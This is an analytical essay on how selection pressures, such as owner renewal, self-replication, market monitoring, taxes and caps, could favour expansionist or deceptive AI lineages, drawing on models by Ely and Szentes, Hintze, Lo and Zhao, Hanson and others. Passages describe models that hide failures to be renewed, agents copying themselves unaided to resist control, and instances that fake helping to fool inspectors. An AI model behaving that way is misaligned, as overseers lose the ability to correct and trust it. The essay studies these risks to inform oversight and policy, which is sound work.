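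He also claims that a deceptive language model has no stake in deceiving, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This goes too far. If owners renew the models whose reports look best, a model that hides its failures well will spread, and its successors will tend to hide theirs too. This can happen even though the owners do all the selecting and would have rejected the model had they known about the failures.

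### A market that can't see inside its machines

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model a problem of this kind in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, people own all the firms, and each firm maximises profit. Machines and humans never compete directly.

Each machine consists of hardware and an AI that controls what it produces. The machines share a fixed supply of electricity. One number, $h$, describes each AI, which puts the first $h$ units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods. The new machines carry the same AI, so $h$ passes from one generation of hardware to the next.

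A numerical example shows what is at stake. Let $H$ machines produce

$$\frac{4H}{H+1}$$

units in total, and let each machine wear out after one round, so that $H$ units must go into replacing them. With one machine, output is 2, of which 1 replaces the machine and 1 is left for people. This is the most that people can get. With three machines, output is 3 and all of it goes into replacements. There are three times as many machines and people have nothing.

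A small error might make one machine's AI produce slightly more machines than it should. If buyers can see exactly how every AI works, they pay less for machines with the faulty one, and firms use those machines less. The faulty line then reproduces slowly and disappears. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is stable in this case.

With even slightly less than perfect transparency, the result reverses. Buyers now see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance. A small error gives the faulty AI a small advantage in reproduction, but the market's ability to punish it shrinks much faster as the error gets smaller. If $\epsilon$ is the size of the error, a simplified version of the faulty AI's growth advantage per generation is

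$$a\epsilon - b\epsilon^2$$

where $b$ is larger when buyers monitor better. However large $b$ is, the advantage is positive for any error smaller than $a/b$. Once the faulty AI has taken over, another small error can do the same. The only stable outcome in Ely and Szentes's model is the one in which machines make nothing except machines and human consumption is zero.

This is a serious challenge to the comforting version of domestication, since profit-seeking humans make all the purchases and still lose everything. But the proof doesn't establish how long the loss takes, and in the model good monitoring can delay it greatly, though not prevent it. In the simplified formula, the most successful error has size $a/2b$ and an advantage of $a^2/4b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 100, the advantage is 0.0025 per generation, and spreading from 1% of machines to half takes about 1,840 generations. If hardware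 lasts five years, that is more than 9,000 years. With much poorer monitoring, where $b$ is 1, it takes 18 generations, or about 90 years.

The model also ties each AI permanently to its hardware. In practice, owners can load a different AI onto a chip in minutes, so an AI that directed a chip factory would not automatically run on the chips it made. Ely and Szentes mention a more realistic link, which is AI that helps to train other AI. If an AI writes the training data for its successor, its quirks could pass to the successor even if the owner replaces all the chips.

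### What it costs a model to reproduce itself

Owners would matter less if models could reproduce without them. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) examined several ways this might work and whether each allows models to evolve as well as multiply.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file of weights | Everything, exactly | A file copy | Multiplies but can't evolve |
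| Write a text from which a new model is trained | The text | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy the weights with random changes | Slightly altered weights | A file copy | Dies out, freezes or improves a little |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The text and some of the parent's knowledge | Days on one chip | Copies the text well but loses much of the knowledge |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a collection of training text | One short training run | Untested |

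For the second method, Hintze used tiny models with at most about 1.2 million weights. Each one wrote a text containing instructions for building and training its offspring, and the offspring learned to write the same text. He took 20 offspring from one model in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Every altered copy in that experiment was broken, because almost any change to a computer program stops it from working.

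He then gave a poor copier some text that could change without breaking the program, and let a population of 100 compete for a fixed amount of computing. The share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5.5% to 92% after 16 generations, mostly because of two accidental changes that had spread to every surviving model.

In another run, Hintze selected parents only by how quickly they reproduced. One mutant reproduced extremely quickly because it barely trained its offspring. It took 99 of the 100 parent slots, but none of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

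Traits that nobody selected for slowly decayed. One lineage began with 100 facts that its model recalled correctly. After 300 steps of selection for accurate and cheap copying, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 correctly. If an owner tests agents only on speed and price, the agents might lose other qualities in the same way.

Copying weights with random changes avoids the cost of training, but it worked badly in Hintze's experiments. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because, in each, a mutation had disabled the step that introduced changes, so every later copy was exact. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations died out.

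Only one experiment used an ordinary language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is among the smallest available. After training on two billion tokens, its child beat chance across seven benchmarks by about a third as much as the parent did. The training took about two days on one Nvidia H200 chip, at a rental cost of $100 to $200. The child passed on the reproductive text much better than it passed on knowledge. Five times as much teaching would take 10 to 16 days, and it is unclear from Hintze's estimates whether any amount would bring the child close to its parent's performance.

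Anybody who has the weights can copy the whole model in minutes, so teaching makes little sense as a way to multiply and is more useful as an illustration of how much an exact copy saves. Hintze concludes that large models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution by these routes, because copying produces no variation and teaching, which does, is expensive.

The untested method combines cheap copying with variation, and people already do something similar. They download a model, train it further and publish the result. Much of the family tree of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face grew this way, and users download some of these models far more than others. People still choose the training data, so this is breeding, but it has many breeders, quick generations and little supervision. It is probably the best place to look for the process Hendrycks describes.

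### If agents escaped their owners

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Selection could then favour agents that resist control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals returning to breeding on their own. Müller and colleagues cite evaluations in which some models copied themselves unaided.

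Exact copies don't vary, so the agents would need a source of inherited differences to evolve. If they had one, every imperfect attempt to remove them would leave behind the ones hardest to find, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this argument from Müller and colleagues and thinks someone will probably release such agents eventually, by accident or out of malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help hunt the feral ones.

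Computer viruses are small, though, and rarely need much from the machines they infect. A leading model may need a whole rack of expensive chips for its first copy, and whoever pays for those chips would probably notice the loss. Hintze similarly argues that the spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms might change that. For now, the capacity limit restrains an escaped agent much more than the speed limit does.

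### Taxing copies

Governments could also limit copying by agents that stay under their owners' control. Hanson argued in 1994 that governments should tax uploads and their copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run, a tax of 50 cents an hour would stop copying for work worth between $1 and $1.50 an hour. An agent doing work worth $40 an hour would keep running and pay the tax, whereas a ban would stop it too.

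He also thought a ban would fail. Without a world government, some country would allow copying, and even a world government might miss hidden copies. Meanwhile, hardware would keep getting cheaper, so copying would arrive more suddenly. The first people copied would have an even larger advantage over later ones, which would increase inequality.

The international problem applies to taxes as well, since a country that taxed agents heavily on its own would encourage companies to build their data centres elsewhere. Hanson's argument about delay applies less well to trained agents, because companies already run them in large numbers. A limit introduced now would slow their growth without postponing their arrival.

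He had two reservations about taxing ems. Ems would earn barely enough to live on, so if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes, or treating ems as property, might provoke them to revolt. He wanted them integrated into society, with friends and business partners among ordinary people. A tax on today's agents falls on their owners and customers, so neither reservation applies unless the agents have interests of their own.

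Hendrycks gives nearly the opposite advice about ownership. He would withhold rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights such as protection from deletion would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. The two positions conflict most sharply if AI systems come to care how people treat them. To avoid that situation, Hendrycks also advises developers not to build systems that can suffer or deserve rights.

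### Capping numbers

A government could instead cap the number of agents. The case for a cap is weak as long as owners pay for the hardware and power their agents use, because owners then stop making copies that earn less than they cost to run.

The case for public control over copying is much stronger if agents can vote or claim public support. Someone who creates a million voters pays for the computers, but the extra votes affect everyone. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that if a population of digital minds kept growing in the Malthusian way, its claims on public support could never be satisfied. A society would struggle to afford a guaranteed income for every mind if it also let every mind copy itself freely.

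Human reproduction leads to the same conflict, but later, since no population can grow forever, even at 1% a year. At that rate, a society has centuries to agree on a limit. It might have only a few months if its population of AI agents doubled in that time.

An owner who reached a limit on the number of agents could still get more work from them by running each one ten times faster or giving it a larger model. A limit on chips or electricity would be harder to evade, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can count conversations inside it. Rules about which models a company may release determine which lineages can start, but once a model has approval, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

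In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about a more drastic limit, a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Opinions were mixed and leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a delay would mean society created such minds when more was at stake. The experts widely expected companies to lead production in the first decade, and their median estimate was that digital minds' total capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. The moratorium would not cover agents without subjective experience, however numerous they became.

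### Banning unsupervised copying

Boudry and his critics all favour banning the release of AI agents that replicate by themselves, but they disagree about how much else to restrict. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and would base regulation on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that restrictions can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which kept more polluting fuels in use.

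A regulator would also have to decide which systems such a ban covers. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to enforce until somebody turns it into measurements. The paper proposes assessing the whole system around a model, since the same weights could be harmless in a chatbot and risky in a program that copies, alters and selects its own agents. An agent that starts ten helpers on its user's account would be a borderline case, because the user has set the budget but may never know how many copies it paid for.

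## Does cheap copying favour expansionist lineages?

Cheap copying speeds up both restrained and expansionist lineages, so it makes a takeover faster only where it widens the gap between their growth rates. A tax or cap on copies also affects both, by slowing them down. The table shows how long a lineage takes to grow from 1% of the population to half, and how much of that time is left once it reaches 10%.

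| The lineage's growth | Everyone else's growth | From 1% to half | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | None | 115 years | 55 years |
| Threefold a year | Twofold a year | 11 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold a year | Twofold a year | Under 3 years | 16 months |
| Tenfold a year | Tenfold a year | Never | Never |

The first row roughly compares the Hutterites of 1950 with a population of constant size. If the growth rates differ by half a percentage point, the same rise takes 919 years. In the last row, both lineages grow faster than any human population ever has, but their relative sizes stay the same.

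The gap also has to last. In the threefold case, the whole population would grow about 5,000-fold before the lineage reached half of it. If chip capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, AI chips will need a tenth of today's electricity supply in under six years, and by then the lineage would make up only about 10% of the population. The tenfold case fits within chip capacity more easily, because the total population grows only 14-fold, about as much as chip capacity would in the same three years.

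### Why high profits widen the gap

Two owners can run the same model on the same kind of chips and still grow at different rates, because one reinvests more. Suppose an expansionist owner reinvests all its profits and everybody else reinvests half. If a year's profit is 4% of the money invested, the expansionist grows by 4% a year and the others by 2%, and the expansionist's share of total investment takes 237 years to rise from 1% to half. If the profit is 200% and the reinvestment rates stay the same, the expansionist triples every year while the others double, and the same rise takes 11 years.

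Faster returns on investment in growth seem to be the main way cheap copying could favour expansion. A farmer who put everything into raising children waited fifteen or twenty years for the first adult worker. An agent that does work worth $40 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run could pay for a $50,000 chip in about two months.

Such profits shrink once rivals run equally good models. If profits fall to 10% a year, the takeover in the example takes 99 years, and if they fall to zero, neither owner grows.

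Even then, chips wear out, and owners who spend more on replacing them can keep gaining share, at a pace that depends on how long chips last. Suppose power is so scarce that the total number of chips stays fixed, and that each round of replacement increases the expansionist lineage's chips by a fifth relative to everyone else's. The lineage needs about 25 rounds to go from 1% of all chips to half. If chips last five years, this takes 126 years, whereas a human lineage with the same advantage in surviving children would need about 750.

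### Hanson on the selection of values

So far the owners' habits have stayed fixed. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that fast copying would also change which values are common.

Hanson reasoned that people hold their values largely because those values helped their ancestors multiply in the conditions of the time. If children inherit values and conditions stay the same for long enough, selection should favour whatever leads to the largest population the technology can support. But rising wealth has changed conditions within a few centuries, only about a dozen human generations, so he regarded Europe's low birth rates as a temporary mismatch that selection hadn't had time to correct.

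He worried that small minorities with exceptionally large families might eventually dominate, and gave the Hutterites as an example. But Hutterite families shrank long before the group was large enough to displace anyone.

Because ems would copy quickly and each copy would start with exactly its original's values, selection could keep up with a changing world. Lenders would speed up selection further by seeking out capable ems with the most extreme and pliable values, since those would be the most likely to repay. Hanson thought selection would still be limited by how fast one person's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

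Because ems buy their copies, he expected selection to favour the values that bring a lineage the highest long-run return on its spending, including spending on new copies, new skills and rest. Ems reluctant to copy themselves would end up with little of the wealth and a small share of the population. Ems who made copies just because they liked having many would become more numerous for a while but would also lose out in the long run.

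Suppose two lineages each start with $1 million. One spends it all on copies and, because many of them find little work, earns 5% a year. The other spends half on copies and half on training and tools, and earns 20%. The first starts with twice as many copies, but if both keep to these proportions, the second overtakes it in the sixth year. The most successful lineage in Hanson's account therefore invests well rather than becoming as poor as possible. Its members rest when rest makes them more productive, but they give up any comfort that doesn't raise their earnings.

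He also expected attitudes to death to change. Suppose a venture gives each copy that takes part a 50% chance of becoming three copies and a 50% chance of being destroyed. Most people would refuse to take part. But if the copies' outcomes are independent, a lineage that sends all 1,000 of its copies will have about 1,500 afterwards, so lineages that accept the risk outgrow those that don't.

If all the copies share the same luck, sending all of them wipes out the lineage at the first failure. The lineage does best by risking a quarter of its copies each time, which gives long-run growth of about 6% a round. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of each round's growth factor, so one total loss outweighs any number of good rounds. Hanson similarly suggested in a footnote that selection would favour roughly logarithmic preferences over the returns from short, independent periods.

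### The economics behind Hanson's argument

Hanson cited the economists Hansson and Stuart for the claim that selection favours the largest sustainable population. Their paper, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), models an economy in which population size depends on available resources and selection acts on people's preferences. In equilibrium, everybody has the preferences that give the greatest reproductive success their resources allow, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

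People in this equilibrium also care about future generations as much as their own. They save at the golden-rule rate, which allows the highest consumption that can be sustained across generations. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, this means saving a third of income. A society that saves only a tenth consumes about 26% less than it could, because it has too few tools and buildings. One that saves 60% consumes about 20% less, because it spends so much on maintaining them. As among Hanson's ems, those who invest too little or too much lose out.

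Real people often don't save this way. The economist Jason Collins points out in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, while some Asian countries come closer to it or may even exceed it. He suggests that risks affecting everybody at once might explain part of the difference.

Selection in the model doesn't always lead to crowding either. Collins reports that Hansson and Stuart expected harsh environments to favour people who work hard and save more, which leaves a sparse population with a lot of capital per person. They thought this might explain why people first escaped Malthusian conditions in regions with harsh winters.

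Selection leads toward an equilibrium, but people may never reach it if conditions keep changing. Hanson added that copying could get them there sooner. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) recommended the paper to a mailing list whose members hoped for a glorious future civilisation, and asked whether their descendants would still want the same things.

### When helping people pays

If selection removes traits that give AI agents no reproductive advantage, it might also remove any tendency they have to help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when that tendency would survive.

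They count the AI population in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a set of instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Starting another copy doesn't begin a new generation.

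An instance is either self-directed or helping. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into replication, so a fully self-directed lineage is an extreme kind of expansionist lineage. A helping instance, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned", spends some of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work. Neither label implies that an instance has intentions.

Lo and Zhao argue that shared failures can favour lineages that help people, even though self-directed instances can also run on any extra chips that people build because the help made them richer. Copies of a model have the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so one software fault or power shortage can stop all of them at once, and somebody has to decide which ones to restore. If people restore the instances that helped them, helping works like insurance. The lineage grows slightly more slowly in ordinary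 times, but part of it is saved when all the copies fail.

Let $p$ be the chance of such a failure in each generation, $c$ the share of its resources that a helper gives up, and $f$ the share of the lineage's instances that help. Suppose people always recognise the helpers, restore only them, and give no other rewards. Let $k$ be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. Apart from a constant, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

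$$p\ln(k+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-cf)$$

The first term covers failures, when helping saves instances, and the second covers ordinary generations, when it costs growth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the helping share that grows fastest:

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)k$$

(If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1.)

Suppose a failure happens in one generation out of 50 and helpers give up 10% of their resources. A lineage that can't restore itself does best when 20% of its instances help. With no helpers, it would die out at the first failure. If every instance helped, it would lose 10% of its output in every ordinary generation, compared with 2% when 20% help.

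The share falls quickly if a lineage can restore itself or if people make mistakes. In the table, "95%" means people restore a helper with probability 0.95 and a self-directed instance with probability 0.05.

| Self-restoration, compared with people's ability | How accurately people choose | Helping share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.20 |
| None | 95% | 0.15 |
| None | 85% | 0 |
| A tenth | 100% | 0.10 |
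| A tenth | 95% | 0.04 |
| A quarter | 100% | 0 |

Once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it, the share is zero however carefully people choose. People might still restore some of its instances, but this wouldn't make up for the losses from helping.

Rewards in ordinary times make a large difference. With perfect recognition, a bonus worth a tenth of an instance's normal output fully offsets what the instance loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps. Customers today regularly pay for useful work, so the example without rewards is probably harsher than present conditions. But customers reward agents for helping them, even when this harms the public.

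### How growth can end the helping

People may be able to restore only a limited number of instances after a failure. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, people's total capacity to help is fixed, so each instance gets less help on average as the AI population grows.

Suppose a lineage matches the example, except that at first it can restore itself only a fortieth as well as people can. Its best helping share is about 0.18. If the AI population then grows about eightfold, each instance gets so little help from people that the best share falls to zero. This would take a little over two years if the population grew as fast as chip capacity has recently. Growth can therefore remove the reason for restraint even if nobody becomes better at recovering from failures. This reasoning doesn't apply when the help is a software patch, since one patch can repair every copy.

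A lineage could also invest in its own backups. In the example with perfect recognition, each unit of output spent on helping brings up to ten units of restoration from people. If a unit spent on backups brings more than ten, selection favours putting the whole insurance budget into backups, and helping stops.

People might be the first to give up their side of the arrangement, because finding out which instances helped takes effort and those who skip it may benefit anyway. Lo and Zhao show that if everybody benefits equally, selection among people removes those who make the effort. That selection would take human generations, but people can also stop making the effort much sooner.

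### Whether the helping is enough

Selection could preserve some helping without preserving people. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Let $b$ be the benefit of helping and $d$ the damage from self-directed activity. If AI's influence on human growth has no upper limit, and AI can outgrow people even without their help, both populations keep growing when the helping share is above

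$$\frac{d}{b+d}$$

Below this level, the human population eventually declines to zero. With a helping share of 0.10, helping would have to do about nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

In the model, AI lineages that can't restore themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because they depend on people to restore failed instances. As the human population declines, people restore fewer instances, which leaves fewer to do harm.

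Between these cases, the outcome depends largely on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which a larger human population was better able to restore AI. In 52% of them, people reached a safe level of helping within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation held back AI growth while the human population grew. In one unsuccessful run, there was only one failure, and AI grew too quickly.

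Another test used 400,000 combinations of assumed values for lineages that couldn't restore themselves. The helping share was high enough in only 2.4% of the combinations, but this rose to 36% when people paid a bonus worth a fifth of an instance's output. These percentages aren't estimates of how likely people are to survive, because nobody has good data on how often such failures happen or how much harm self-directed agents would do.

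The model includes that harm as an assumption, without a mechanism for it. It also leaves out the companies that decide which AI models to run. It assumes that instances act independently, so that a fifth of a lineage can help while the rest don't, but copies of one AI model may well act alike. If all of them did the same thing in each generation, a lineage would grow fastest by always helping or never helping. In the example with perfect recognition, it would grow fastest by never helping once it could restore itself even 0.6% as well as people can.

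Most of the results also assume that lineages reach the best helping share immediately, but selection takes time. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which AI systems replicate, with 50 AI generations to each human one. In three cases, the median time to get close to the best share ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. That is at least 300 years, comparable to the time a useful custom takes to spread among New Guinea clans. Selection is faster when the differences between lineages are larger. If helping reduces replication by 5% per AI generation and people treat all instances alike, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to a self-directed one, falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

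### Restrained owners can copy too

Restrained owners can respond to an expansionist rival by growing as fast as it does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a more general idea, that a group of people with similar resources to an AI with bad aims could match any strategy it might use to gain long-run influence, and gain about as much. The group could reinvest everything now and later spend the proceeds on what they value.

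A lineage that gives up resources once loses share only once. If two equal lineages reinvest all their profits and one makes a single gift of half its chips, its share falls from a half to a third and stays there. If it instead gives away half its profits every year, its share keeps falling. Christiano similarly argued that people who care less than others about the long-term future might lose influence once but not keep falling behind.

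The writer Wei Dai replied that even a single loss could take away much of what the future might offer. He also doubted that people could match every strategy, since they make mistakes and may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to them would then do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that an owner need not understand each plan and could tell an AI to make money and keep the owner in control. But he too worried that people might hand their resources to AI systems with other aims.

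*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), shows how much imitation matters by comparing a population whose types never change with one in which the less successful type learns. Suppose a lineage starts as 1% of the population and triples each generation while the others double. If the others never change, the lineage makes up half the population in about 11 generations. If they instead close half the remaining difference in behaviour each generation, the growth gap shrinks roughly fourfold each time, and the lineage's share never reaches 2%.

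The restrained owners survive in this example only by behaving like the expansionist. Reinvesting everything until the race is over makes sense if the race ends. If it never ends, they never spend anything on art, leisure or other people, and the expansionist way of life spreads even though no one is displaced.

Some values may be hard to match even then. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which somebody who wanted the galaxy for some purpose wouldn't do. Coordination doesn't help, because a locust doesn't want to save the resources that both sides are wasting.

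Hanson's argument about reckless copying gives some reason to doubt that locusts would win. A lineage that destroys its resources has less to invest, so waste helps it only where arriving first matters more than what is left afterwards. Carlsmith isn't sure how such a race would turn out, because it depends on the physics of space travel and on whether defenders have an advantage. He also says that owners who won't lie or steal, or who must protect frail human beings, could fall behind rivals without those limits.

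### Identical copies add no variation

Exact copying gives selection no new variants to work with. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to show how much selection can still achieve. Without mutation, the average growth factor of a population rises each generation by

$$\frac{\text{variance of the growth factor}}{\text{average growth factor}}$$

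If 1% of agents triple each generation and the rest double, the average growth factor is 2.01 and rises by about 0.005 in the next generation. If half triple and half double, it rises by 0.1. If all the agents are identical, it doesn't rise. Selection can therefore make the fastest-growing type already present more common, but it can't produce a faster one.

Selection can't favour an expansionist lineage that nobody creates, and a rare lineage also takes longer to spread. Lo and Zhao's companion paper finds that the expected delay grows with the logarithm of the type's rarity, so an expansionist lineage that starts at one in a million takes about three times as long to reach a 50% share as one that starts at 1%.

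In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much compute each AI gets. Reproductive success need not rise over time, because a successful AI can design poor successors. But it does converge on the highest reachable level if reachable success has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself. Exact copying can thus preserve good designs, which selection can then spread.

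This slows the selection of agents, but probably not enough to prevent expansionist lineages from appearing. An owner can change how agents spend money by writing new instructions, which takes minutes and doesn't require training a new model. An instruction to put every spare dollar into more copies could make a restrained group of agents expansionist overnight.

### The owner may be the lineage that grows

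A company can expand even if its AI agents have modest aims, because it owns the chips and decides how to use the profits. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. When a parent hires a security guard to look after the children, for example, the guard's work serves the parent's values. Similarly, AI agents might do nearly all the work in an economy while people's values still determined its purpose.

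Hanson's argument applies less well to an economy of this kind. His ems own wealth and pass their values to exact copies. A company's habits are less stable, because shareholders can demand dividends or a new chief executive can spend the profits on something else. An expansionist company could become restrained within a year, switching from swords to jewellery in Levine and Modica's terms, without any change to its agents.

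Selection among companies can still favour expansion if some keep reinvesting more than others. But there are few such companies, and competition authorities or mismanagement might stop one before it reached half the market.

The agents' behaviour matters more if owners lose track of it. Carlsmith finds it strange to picture people's values directing a separate workforce of AIs, and doubts that the two would divide so neatly. If agents make a company's investment decisions unchecked, any inclination they had to buy more chips would affect its growth, whatever the shareholders wanted.

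### Less time to respond

Rivals and governments can respond to an expansionist lineage, but if it grows much faster than the rest, they have to notice it early. If a lineage grows tenfold a year and everyone else grows twofold, yearly surveys would show its share of all agents rising from 1% to 5%, 20% and then 56%. A large data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a rival that started building when the lineage reached 10% would finish too late.

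Some responses are much faster. A rival can load a different model onto chips it already owns within hours, or outbid the lineage for chips about to leave the factory. A government can order a data centre to shut down. Whoever controls the power supply can quickly shrink even a fast-growing AI lineage, if they are willing to act, whereas stopping the growth of a human people usually took war, expulsion or the loss of its land, and could take generations.

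Values like those of Carlsmith's locusts might require stronger measures, such as banning the creation of agents that hold them or limiting how far a lineage may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of such restriction, but it also frightens him. Authorities powerful enough to enforce these limits everywhere could become oppressive or stop growth and experiment altogether.

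Milder penalties can also fail. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces an instance's output by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and replicating outside official channels reduces it by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Under these assumptions, helpers grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a penalised instance's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, self-directed instances still grow faster. If it is larger, instances that pretend to help grow faster than honest helpers, because inspectors sometimes penalise honest helpers by mistake.
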